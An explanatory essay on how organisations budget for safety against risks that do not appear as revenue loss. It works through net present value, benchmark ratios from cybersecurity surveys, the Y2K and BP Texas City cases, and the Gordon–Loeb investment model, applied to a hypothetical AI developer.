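# How organisations set safety budgets for risks that do not appear as revenue loss

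## Risks whose costs do not reach the accounts

A safety budget is the money, staff and computing power an organisation commits to reducing a risk, along with the delay it is willing to accept. Hospitals, airlines, banks and chemical plants all have one, though they may not call it that. Some risks threaten the organisation's own income. A shop, for example, can count the stock it loses to theft and use that to work out what guards and cameras are worth. Other risks cause little loss that would ever appear in the organisation's accounts. The harm may fall on strangers, come once in fifty years, come after the managers responsible have retired, or never come at all because the precautions worked. The organisation must still decide how much to spend on reducing these risks, without the loss figure that would normally settle the amount.

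Companies that train large AI models spend part of their safety budgets on finding out what their models can do. In a safety evaluation, staff use structured tests to check whether a model behaves dangerously or has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. Both take time, skilled people, and computing power that the developer could otherwise use to train its next model or serve its customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, points out that a firm that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. That loss belongs in the safety budget, even though the firm receives no invoice for it.

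### The ordinary test for a spending request

A manager who asks a company for money normally has to show that the spending will bring in more than it costs, through added revenue or avoided losses. For example, a new cooling system for a data centre might cost $10m and cut the electricity bill by $4m a year for four years. The savings total $16m, but money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, so the finance department discounts each year's saving. At a discount rate of 10%, the savings are worth 4/1.1 + 4/1.1² + 4/1.1³ + 4/1.1⁴, or about $12.7m today. This exceeds the cost by $2.7m, a surplus called the net present value, so the request is approved. A cruder measure is the payback period, the time the savings take to cover the cost, which here is two and a half years.

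*The theory and practice of corporate finance*, a survey of 392 chief financial officers, found that large firms rely heavily on present-value methods, while small firms are more likely to use payback. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, compared surveys of finance chiefs taken two decades apart and found that their decision rules were conservative, simple and slow to change.

Companies apply the same calculation to avoided losses. A company that lost $3m to payment fraud last year will readily pay $1m for software that halves the fraud, because the $3m loss appears in its accounts. If a loss is uncertain, the finance department can use the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss, usually per year, multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing $5m then counts as $500,000 a year. The marginal benefit of a precaution is the further cut in expected loss that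 the next portion of spending buys. A company that applies the calculation consistently keeps spending as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the extra cost.

### The example firm

A hypothetical AI developer, the example firm, shows how this test treats a large and unlikely harm. The firm does not exist, and its figures are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. It has revenue of $20bn a year and spends $15bn a year on research and development. Each year there is a 2% chance of one severe incident involving its models. The incident would cost the firm $1bn in repairs, legal claims and departing customers. It would cost outsiders $49bn: 3,000 deaths at $13m each, which makes $39bn, plus $10bn of damage. (The $13m is a value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death.)

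| Who bears the loss | Loss if the incident happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1bn | $20m |
| Outsiders | $49bn | $980m |
| Everyone together | $50bn | $1bn |

The firm's own expected loss, $20m a year, equals about nine hours of its revenue. The expected loss to everyone, $1bn a year, is 5% of its revenue. Delay looks expensive compared with the smaller figure. If one model brings in a tenth of revenue, launching it a week late defers about $38m of sales, nearly twice the firm's own expected annual loss. The 2% is the least certain input, because a real developer has no long record of such incidents from which to estimate it.

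### Harm that falls on outsiders

External harm is harm that an organisation causes to outsiders and is not charged for. It makes up 98% of the expected loss in the example. Suppose the firm's safety staff ask for $30m a year for evaluations that would lower the chance of the incident from 2% to 1.5%. The marginal benefit to the firm is 0.5% of $1bn, or $5m, so a finance department that applies the ordinary test will reject the request. If it counted everyone's losses, the benefit would be $250m, far more than the evaluations cost. The finance department's arithmetic is correct, but the ordinary test leaves out the other $245m. Managers who care about that amount can still approve the request, but they then need some other way of deciding how much to spend.

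On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, disabled computers around the world, grounding planes, shutting businesses and stopping markets (Gorelick, 2024). Five days later the insurance firm Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4bn. The average was $44m a company, with a range from $6m for manufacturers to $143m for airlines. This is an early estimate from a business that sells cover for outages. It includes only lost revenue and extra expenses at very large companies (Society of Actuaries, *CrowdStrike Disruption*), so it leaves out the losses of small businesses and stranded passengers.

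CrowdStrike is a fairly mild case, because its customers can complain, sue or change supplier, which gives it some reason to test its updates. That pressure is missing in an example from Bengio and colleagues, in which someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, but may never have been a customer who could take their business away from the developer.

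### Losses too rare for a typical year

Even the $1bn loss that the example firm would bear itself may not appear in its accounts for decades, because incidents are rare. At a 2% yearly chance, the firm has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an incident (0.98^10), and it would take 35 years for an incident to become more likely than not. Until one happens, the accounts show the safety budget as a cost, with no visible benefit to set against it. The expected loss of $20m a year never appears in the accounts, which show no loss until an incident occurs and then show $1bn.

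Accounting rules do not let a company record the cost of an accident before it happens. Under the international standard, the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37*, a company books a provision (a liability of uncertain timing or amount) only if it will probably have to pay. The version issued by the AASB, Australia's accounting standards board, defines "probable" as more likely than not and adds that the company must have a present obligation. A 2% chance falls far below that threshold, and an accident that has not happened creates no obligation. A company must disclose a possible liability that does not meet these conditions in the notes to its accounts, unless the chance of paying is remote.

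The American rule of 1975, which the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reprints in *AU Section 337B* (1975), works in much the same way. A company may charge a loss against income only if the loss had probably occurred by the date of the accounts and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. Before that rule, an uninsured American company could record a yearly charge for expected losses. For the example firm, the charge would have been the $20m. Critics of the practice fairly objected that accidents do not build up month by month as rent does. But the rule means that spending on prevention lowers this year's reported profit, while running the risk does not.

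The CrowdStrike outage shows that even large companies can leave most of a rare loss uninsured when insurance is available. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the estimated $5.4bn that Fortune 500 companies lost, partly because many companies had agreed to bear a large first portion of any loss themselves, and partly because policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost. Gorelick reported that Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, and CyberCube, an analytics firm, also expected the great majority of the damage to go uninsured. The outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three-quarters of the top health-care organisations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

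A company that can absorb a $44m loss may sensibly refuse to pay an insurer's margin, so thin cover does not prove a mistake. But buyers who size their policies by the claims of ordinary years would also tend to buy thin cover, and the estimates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Losses that arrive years later

*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the cost of memory for the IBM 7094 computer in the early 1960s at around $1 per byte. Programmers saved about $2 per date by storing only the last two digits of the year. They expected these two-digit years to disappear as owners replaced their machines, but many remained, and by the late 1990s companies were paying to find and correct them before 2000, when software might read "00" as 1900. The report lists repair estimates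 that were still rising. AT&T's had gone from $300m to $900m, and General Motors' from between $400m and $500m to $890m.

The ordinary test would have approved the shortcut, since at a discount rate of 10%, $28 of repairs 35 years away counts for no more than $1 today. Given what memory cost at the time, that approval would not have been obviously wrong. Keeping the shortcut after memory became cheap is harder to defend. The reason for it had faded, but each year's managers could still leave the repair to their successors at no cost in their own accounts. Long forecasts would not have helped them much. Graham found that companies regard their internal forecasts as reliable only two years ahead, so a harm due in the tenth year enters the calculation as a guess, if at all.

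Postponement also brings benefits over much shorter periods. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, and described a loop that begins when a plant falls behind its production target and supervisors move hours from maintenance to production. Output rises at once, and because machines take time to wear out, there is what they call a "grace period". Then the machines begin to fail more often, the plant falls behind again, and supervisors take still more hours from maintenance. A manager at an electronics plant recalled supervisors who "never had time to make improvements or do preventative maintenance". The cases mainly concern output and quality rather than safety, but safety tests compete for the same working hours.

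### Losses that someone prevented

When a precaution works, the loss it prevented is not recorded, so the outcome looks the same as if the precaution had been unnecessary. The best-known example is the repair of computer systems that stored years as two digits. The United States spent an estimated $100bn on it, including $8.5bn within the federal government. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee, recorded hundreds of computer faults but no serious disruption, and concluded that the spending had been necessary.

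The same report contains much of the evidence for doubting this. Countries that started late and, according to most analysts, spent less per head had fewer problems than the committee had expected. Late in 1999, analysts of test results put the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, at 0.001%. Forecasts from about a year earlier had put it at 2% to 3%, at least 2,000 times as high. The committee offered possible explanations for the foreign results. Outsiders knew little about how much those countries depended on computers, and they may have underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999, when latecomers could copy the methods of those who had started earlier. Some organisations also turned their clocks back as a temporary fix. These explanations are plausible, but they do not provide a figure for the damage that the $100bn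 prevented.

Even the Y2K faults that did occur were poorly recorded. The Senate Special Committee noted that companies had no incentive to report them, and 32 countries declared no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to a later retrospective in Slate, the committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent.

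Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, defended federal Y2K spending by comparing it with that of private companies. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that the companies' boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars on unnecessary work. The argument has some force, since the companies were spending their own money. But the boards had much the same forecasts as the government, and they could not observe the prevented losses any more than Horn could.

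## Budgeting as a share of revenue, IT spending or last year's budget

Stephen Horn judged federal Y2K spending against what private companies had spent. Many organisations also set their budgets by looking at what others spend. They usually compare themselves using a benchmark ratio, which is the budget as a share of a figure such as revenue, information technology (IT) spending or research and development spending, so that companies of different sizes can be compared. Cybersecurity is the best-documented example, because survey firms publish new ratios every year. Security managers also share Horn's problem, because an attack they prevented leaves no loss in the accounts.

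### From a denominator to a budget

A manager who uses this method first chooses the figure that the budget will be a share of. Revenue is a common choice because every company knows it and it roughly follows the number of customers, machines and records that need protection. The manager then finds the average share spent by a peer group, usually companies of similar size in the same industry, and adjusts it for anything unusual about their own company, such as stricter regulation or a recent attack. Finally, the manager has to defend any remaining gap between the company's share and the average.

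Retail and hospitality companies spent an average of 0.75% of revenue on security in 2025. At that rate, the example firm, with revenue of $20bn, would have a safety budget of $150m a year. The percentage comes from another industry and covers another kind of risk, but a young industry with few companies has to use benchmarks from other industries.

The $150m budget is seven and a half times the firm's own expected loss of $20m a year, and 15% of the $1bn expected loss to everyone. Both ratios are coincidences, because the calculation uses neither the 2% chance of an incident nor the 3,000 deaths. The budget would stay at $150m if the chance of an incident doubled to 4%, but would rise to $300m if revenue doubled and the hazard did not change. A manager can account for the hazard at the adjustment step, but the method has no rule for deciding whether a more dangerous product needs twice the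 average or ten times.

### What companies spend on security

The 0.75% comes from RH-ISAC (2026), a group through which retailers, restaurants and hotels share information about cyber threats. It surveyed 201 security chiefs in December 2025 and found that average security spending had risen from 0.57% of revenue in 2024 to 0.75% in 2025. As a share of IT spending, it rose only from 5.7% to 5.8%, because IT spending had grown too. A minority of heavy spenders pulled the average up, while 53% of companies spent 0.5% of revenue or less. If the example firm matched the median company instead of the average, its budget would be at most $100m.

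IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers more industries. IANS, which sells advice to security chiefs, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 587 security chiefs between April and August 2025. Finance and technology companies each made up about a fifth of the sample, and 88% of respondents worked in the United States. Average security spending was 0.69% of revenue, the same as in 2024 and up from 0.50% in 2020. Security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% as companies spent more on AI and cloud computing.

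The two surveys report similar averages for security spending as a share of revenue, but as a share of IT spending, one average is nearly twice the other. The mix of industries may explain some of that difference. The rest is hard to explain because both surveys rely on what security chiefs report about their own companies, and RH-ISAC's answers are inconsistent. Its respondents put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and security at 5.8% of IT spending, which makes security about 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the 0.75% they gave when asked directly. RH-ISAC acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote and suggests that respondents may have estimated their answers. It also calculated the averages from the midpoints of ranges, leaving out the open-ended range above 10%.

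RH-ISAC received replies from 193 of the 335 members it invited but only 8 of the 300 non-members, so its averages mostly describe companies that had already joined a group to improve their security. IANS had more than 750 respondents in 2024, according to Security Magazine's *New research shows 12% of CISOs faced budget declines in 2024* (2024). It starts each year with the previous year's respondents and adds new ones, so a shift of a few hundredths of a percentage point could reflect a change in who answered.

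Large companies probably spend a smaller share of revenue than small ones, because some security costs barely grow with sales. Any company needs someone to watch for intrusions, whether it sells $500m or $20bn of goods a year. This fits IANS's findings that teams of fewer than ten people must still cover the basic functions, and that staffing at large organisations typically grows more slowly than the organisation. RH-ISAC found that 58% of companies with revenue below $2bn had no more than five security staff, and that 78% of those above $25bn had at least 100. Those ranges are too wide to give a ratio of staff to revenue. For example, five people at a $1bn company is five per billion dollars of revenue, and 120 at a $30bn company is four. If the share does fall with size, the 0.75% average is too high for the example firm, since about four in ten of RH-ISAC's respondents worked at companies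 with revenue below $2bn.

### The denominator problem

The choice of denominator can change the budget more than any later adjustment. IT spending is especially awkward for an AI developer, because its product runs on the same kind of computers that other companies count as office equipment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus (reported in The Indian Express, 2026). The example firm's budget therefore depends on whether it counts such spending as IT.

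| Denominator for the example firm | Share applied | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $20bn | 0.75%, retail and hospitality average | $150m |
| Revenue, $20bn | 0.69%, average across industries | $138m |
| IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, $780m | 5.8%, retail and hospitality average | $45m |
| IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, $780m | 10.9%, average across industries | $85m |
| IT spending including computing for AI models, at 55% of revenue, $11bn | 5.8%, retail and hospitality average | $638m |

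All five budgets use published averages, and the highest is fourteen times the lowest. The firm could also set its safety budget as a share of research and development spending. The budget would be $5bn if the firm followed proposals that AI developers devote a third of that spending to safety.

Revenue can also change much faster than the hazard. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16bn in the first half of 2025 and $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. A safety budget fixed at 0.75% of revenue would have grown fourteenfold, from $8.7m to $122m per half-year. The hazard had probably grown too, since the models were more capable and customers used them more, but sales figures don't measure by how much. Over the same period the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33bn to $8.95bn, so a budget tied to computing would have less than quadrupled. The smaller budgets at the start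 may matter most, because a developer trains its next model while its income still comes from earlier ones. A budget tied to current revenue can therefore be lowest when the company is deciding how to test a new model. A price war could similarly cut a mature company's safety budget by halving its revenue, even if the same people used the same models.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Some of those breaches may have harmed only Anthropic, but if a company with a revenue-linked safety budget expelled such customers, its budget would fall by the same 5% to 7%.

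Money is also only part of a safety budget. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. A security ratio would include the wages and software that went into that protection but not the delay, which could easily have cost more.

### What an average leaves out

An industry average shows what companies spend, and all of them may be spending too little. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them security chiefs at large organisations. IBM sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory. Some 46% of the participants thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, but only 7% thought so of their peers, and 64% said their peers spent too little. A further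 29% said peers spent money in the wrong areas, an answer the question did not offer. An executive who thinks peers spend too little, or in the wrong areas, has little reason to copy their average.

In the IANS survey, only 11% of respondents considered their teams adequately staffed, which also suggests underspending. Security chiefs have an interest in saying that they need more people, so these answers do not prove it. There is a stronger reason to expect underspending on external harm. If every company in a peer group budgets by the ordinary test, the average of their budgets leaves out harm to outsiders, however many companies take part.

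Companies also differ in which costs they include in a security budget. Gartner's *Consult the Board* (2024) found that 16 of 23 organisations kept security inside the IT budget. One retailer's security chief told RH-ISAC that transferring work to other departments had reduced the security budget, although the company was still doing the work. Responsibilities have also moved towards security teams. According to IANS, most security chiefs did not control the systems that manage staff identities and access five years ago, but nearly all do today. Part of the rise from 0.50% to 0.69% of revenue may therefore be spending that was previously counted in other budgets.

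The most useful way to check a benchmark would be to see whether companies with higher ratios suffer fewer or smaller breaches, but neither RH-ISAC nor IANS pairs its budget figures with breach figures. The closest evidence is an RH-ISAC survey in which security chiefs rate how developed their own programmes are, from 1 to 5, on a framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Average scores did not change between 2024 and 2025, while spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue. This is only mild evidence against the idea that a higher ratio buys better security, because new spending may take more than a year to show results and a self-assigned score is a weak substitute for a count of breaches.

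Even a survey that recorded breaches would need careful interpretation. Moore and colleagues describe a large retailer whose management was ready to invest substantially in security after a well-publicised breach. In a single year's data, such a company would show a high ratio of security spending and a bad breach record, even though the breach had caused the spending. Researchers would have to follow the same companies for years and allow for differences in how attractive they are to attackers.

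### Why managers use ratios anyway

Few security chiefs say they copy their peers' budgets. When Moore and colleagues asked participants to rank the ways they decided which threats to address first, the most common answers were industry best practice and frameworks (structured lists of risks and protective measures). Calculations such as return on investment came fourth, and most people who chose them ranked them third out of three. Few participants named what their peers were doing, although industry best practice is partly a record of what peers do.

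Several participants had considered the calculations and rejected them. One did not want to tell his board that there was a 20% chance of a $20m breach within five years, because he doubted it would persuade executives. A health-care security chief called return on investment "a fallacy" in security, which he regarded as a necessary cost. Others were more hopeful. A security chief at a financial company had tested a code-review programme for nine months and concluded that finding flaws early saved $1m to $2m. It was the first security calculation he had seen that he thought could convince the business side.

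Frameworks do not always determine decisions. One participant noticed that his team often skipped the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team considered the most important. The researchers wondered whether frameworks define people's beliefs about risk or only support them, and the same doubt applies to benchmark ratios. IANS's *The Latest Security Budget Trends & Benchmarks* promotes its data as a way to justify requests for money and staff. A manager who has already decided to ask for more can look for a peer group with a higher average.

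Boards also encourage simple comparisons. Most of the experts in *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, said that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" A security chief can answer in one sentence by comparing the company's budget share with the industry average. Explaining attack probabilities would take longer, and the directors would have trouble checking the answer.

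Benchmarking against a survey costs far less than studying the company's own risks, and it can reveal an outlier. If the example firm spent $10m a year on safety, or 0.05% of revenue, its directors would be right to ask why that was a fifteenth of the average, even if nobody knew whether the average was correct. A budget fixed as a share of revenue also shrinks only if revenue does. This protects it during long periods without an incident, when a finance department that wanted visible results would be tempted to cut it.

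However, companies do not seem to use ratios as a floor of that kind. In IANS's survey, 47% of security chiefs said that revenue had grown faster than their budgets, and 21% said the reverse. When RH-ISAC asked why budgets were expected to increase in 2026, 37% cited company growth and 34% a typical annual change, while only 20% cited increased risk and 7% an incident or breach. Among those who expected a cut, the most common reason was organisation-wide cost cutting. These answers suggest that budgets depend mainly on how well the company is doing.

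### Last year's budget as the denominator

The "typical annual change" in those answers is another benchmark ratio. A company that adds a percentage to last year's budget uses its own past spending as its only benchmark. IANS found that security budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025, half the rate of 2024 and far below the rates of 16% in 2021 and 17% in 2022. About 39% of security chiefs had the same budget as the year before, and 15% had a smaller one.

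Starting from last year's budget takes even less work than a survey, and it gives departments a stable basis for hiring. There can also be practical reasons to increase a budget slowly. Moore and colleagues found that senior managers sometimes refused large increases because they doubted that the security team could recruit enough people to spend the money well. But any mistake in the first budget carries over into all the later ones. At 4% growth, the example firm's $150m would become $156m the next year and would take about 18 years to double. If the firm released a much more dangerous model in the second year, the extra $6m would not reflect the added risk.

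A percentage cut also usually affects some activities more than others. Suppose $90m of the firm's $150m goes on salaries and contracts that it cannot change this year, and the other $60m pays for evaluations that it could postpone. A 25% cut removes $37.5m, all of which has to come from the evaluations, so they lose 62.5% of their funding.

### The cuts at Texas City

BP made a cut of this sort at its refinery in Texas City, in the United States. In 1999, after BP's merger with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting each business unit's cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of the refining division told his managers to treat the target as a directive, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The leader of one refinery thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier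 cuts and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year.

The refinery cut maintenance, inspection and engineering staff, training courses, fire drills, safety committee meetings and "turnarounds" (planned shutdowns for repairs). Capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law fell by $33m, or 45%, between 1998 and 1999, against a target of 25%. The refinery also cut the number of control-board operators for the area where the explosion later happened from two to one, and then gave the remaining operator a third unit to run, according to a summary that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) published with its report. The training staff shrank from 30 people in 1997 to eight in 2004, CBS News reported.

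Peer comparison added to the pressure. BP used data from Solomon Associates, a firm that compared refineries on costs, staffing and reliability, but not on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, so in 2004 its managers set a goal of closing the "25 percent gap in maintenance spending". Yet Solomon's data for the same year ranked the refinery 79th of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment was fit to run. Maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, and much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Part of the apparent overspending was therefore the cost of repairs put off under earlier budgets.

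A study in 2002 had recommended that BP spend $235m more on maintenance. In 2003 an audit described a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money available instead of asking for enough to deal with known risks. The Texas City refinery made more than $1bn in profit in 2004. Late that year BP's refining leadership nevertheless set a "challenge" to cut budgets by another 25% for 2005. The head of the site argued that this was too deep and got less than half of the cut reversed. The site's business plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

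On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a stack that opened directly to the air, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The blast killed 15 workers in or near temporary trailers and injured 180 other people, according to *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (Merritt, 2007). Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that cost considerations had discouraged managers from replacing the stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping material safely. Managers also knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but did not have them repaired.

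BP disputed the link between budget cuts and safety, and its spokesperson argued that the company's own investigation had not found funding decisions to be a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. That is hard to accept, because an internal BP analysis from 2002 had already blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of falling maintenance spending. Nobody can say how much the 25% target contributed to the disaster. Maintenance spending had begun to fall under Amoco, and the operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. Total spending at the refinery rose between 2000 and 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergencies, so a larger budget by itself did not fix the equipment.

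Merritt accepted that every company has to control its costs. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reported that she objected to cutting safety and maintenance budgets at an ageing plant without examining how the cuts would affect the risk of a catastrophe. The Board recommended that the American workplace safety regulator require refineries and chemical plants to review budget cuts for safety, as the rules already required for changes to equipment and procedures.

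## Expected-loss models and the most a firm should spend

To quantify the kind of review the Chemical Safety Board recommended, a company needs to estimate the risk and how much each dollar spent on protection would reduce it. Expected-loss models combine these estimates to find the point at which one more dollar of protection would save less than a dollar of loss. Unlike benchmark ratios, they account for the probability and size of the harm.

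### Frequency multiplied by loss

The simplest expected-loss model is the annual loss expectancy, which is the number of times a year an organisation expects an event to happen, multiplied by the loss each time. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do*, a security blog post from 2006, works through an example with lost laptops. A company has 10,000 employees, each with a 2% chance of losing a laptop, and 40% of the laptops hold personal data. The company should therefore expect to lose 200 laptops, 80 of them with personal data. The post prices the loss at $182 for each name on a laptop. If each of the 80 laptops held 1,000 names, the annual loss expectancy would be 80 × 1,000 × $182, or about $14.6m.

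The post recommends encrypting the disks. That would cost $1m at, say, $100 a laptop, so the company should do it even if the $14.6m estimate is several times too high. The company can also check the estimate by counting the laptops it loses each year.

The example firm has no such count. Its annual loss expectancy is $20m, the same as that of a company that loses $20m to fraud every year. The company with the fraud losses can plan for them, but the example firm needs to know whether it could survive a $1bn loss in one year.

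### Ranges instead of single figures

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method devised by the security executive Jack Jones, replaces single figures with ranges. It splits the frequency of a loss into how often a threat arises and how often it succeeds. It also separates a company's direct costs from the costs of other people's reactions, such as lawsuits and departing customers. Experts usually give a lowest, a highest and a most likely value for each part. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

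A small version can be done by hand. Suppose the example firm's experts think the yearly chance of an incident could be 0.5%, 2% or 8%, and the firm's own loss $250m, $1bn or $4bn, with each value equally likely. The nine combinations give expected losses between $1.25m and $320m a year. The middle value is still $20m, but the average is $61m because the high values are much further from $20m than the low ones. In 10,000 simulated years, about 350 would contain an incident, and about 117 of those incidents would cost $4bn. The directors can use the number of $4bn incidents to decide whether to hold more cash or buy insurance.

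The ranges are still the experts' opinions. Simulation shows what their uncertainty implies for the firm, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Experts who have never seen an incident may also set their ranges too narrow.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

A firm that knows its expected loss still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models that decision using four quantities, and other researchers have been extending the model since.

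| Symbol | Meaning | Example firm, counting only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| v | Chance of the harm if the firm spends nothing extra | 2% a year |
| L | Loss if the harm happens | $1bn |
| z | Extra spending on protection | The amount to be found |
| S(z,v) | Chance that remains after the firm spends z | Depends on how well the spending works |

In the original model, v is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and L already includes the chance of an attempt. The example firm's 2% combines both chances, which leaves the expected loss, vL, unchanged at $20m.

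Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the remaining chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite budget lowers the chance to zero. The firm's total cost is the remaining expected loss, S(z,v) × L, plus the spending, z. The best budget, z*, is the amount at which one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

To get a figure, the firm has to choose a formula for S. A simple one from Gordon and Loeb's paper is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. For the example firm, α is 1 per $10m, so the first $10m halves the chance of an incident, from 2% to 1%. Another $10m lowers it to a third of the original 2%, and another to a quarter. The total cost is then vL/(αz + 1) + z. Setting its derivative to zero gives (αz + 1)² = αvL, and therefore:

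z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best budget is zero.

The budget depends on how much of the risk the money can remove, so a larger risk does not always justify a larger budget. In Gordon and Loeb's second formula, S = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, a company should spend nothing when the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. A company trying to sell one of its divisions may be above 70%, because so many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

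### Two budgets from one formula

If the example firm counts only its own loss, αvL is $20m divided by $10m, or 2. The best budget is (√2 − 1) × $10m, or about $4.1m a year, which lowers the chance of an incident from 2% to 1.41%. If the firm counts the full $50bn loss to everyone, vL is $1bn and αvL is 100, so the best budget is (10 − 1) × $10m, or $90m a year, which lowers the chance to 0.2%.

Both budgets come from the same calculation, but with different definitions of loss. If an incident would kill 3,000 people, the smaller budget leaves an expected 42 deaths a year and the larger one leaves six. The extra $86m would reduce expected losses by about $607m a year, nearly all of which would otherwise fall on outsiders. A finance department that applies the ordinary test would choose the $4.1m budget.

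Even the larger budget may be too low. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, one that treats a 2% chance of losing $1bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $20m. They limit the model to losses that are not catastrophic, because decision-makers facing a very large loss would pay more than its expected value to avoid it. The example firm could probably survive a $1bn loss, which is 5% of its yearly revenue, but a $50bn loss with 3,000 deaths is much harder to treat as non-catastrophic.

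### Where the 37% ceiling comes from

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. They left open whether this ceiling applied to other formulas. According to Ebel and Mitra's *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (2023), two papers independently extended it to all "log-convex" formulas: Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) and Baryshnikov's *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012). A formula is log-convex if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

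Lelarge's proof is short. Call the expected loss that remains at the best budget R. The last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Because the formula is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working backwards through all z* dollars, the original expected loss must have been at least R × e^(z*/R). Dividing the budget by this amount gives:

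z*/(vL) ≤ (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R)

The right-hand side has the form x × e^(−x), which peaks at 1/e when x is 1. A company therefore reaches the ceiling only if every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk and the best budget equals the remaining expected loss. If its expected loss before any spending were $20m, it would spend about $7.4m and still face an expected loss of about $7.4m.

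Most budgets fall well below the 37% ceiling. The example firm's formula never gives more than 25%, and gives that much only when αvL is 4. The firm's $4.1m budget is 21% of its own expected loss, and the $90m budget is 9% of everyone's expected loss. A manager who treated 37% as a recommended share would set the second budget at $368m, about four times the right amount.

The percentage also refers to the expected loss before the new spending. Once the example firm spends $90m, the expected loss to everyone falls to $100m. An auditor who compared the budget with that figure would get 90% and wrongly conclude that the firm was overspending. Similarly, Gordon and Loeb's ceiling applies to spending beyond the protection a company already has, so a company's whole security budget can exceed it without being too large.

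*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives a version of the ceiling in which L includes losses to other organisations and individuals as well as the company's own. For the example firm, this raises the ceiling from $7.4m to $368m.

### When the ceiling fails

Lelarge gives a reason to expect log-convex formulas in practice. Suppose a company can choose among many independent protections, and each one multiplies the remaining chance of harm by some fraction. If one filter stops half of all attacks and a second also stops half, together they let through a quarter. A sensible company buys the best-value protections first, so the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes tends to fall. But if both filters miss the same attacks, they still let through half.

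Lelarge also assumes that the company can buy part of a protection, but many protections are useless until they are complete. If a $15m system would remove all of a $20m expected loss, and half the system would do nothing, the company should buy the whole system even though it costs 75% of the expected loss. Hausken, one of the first researchers to find exceptions to the ceiling, studied a less extreme case in which spending reduces the risk slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Ebel and Mitra report that this pattern also breaks the 37% rule.

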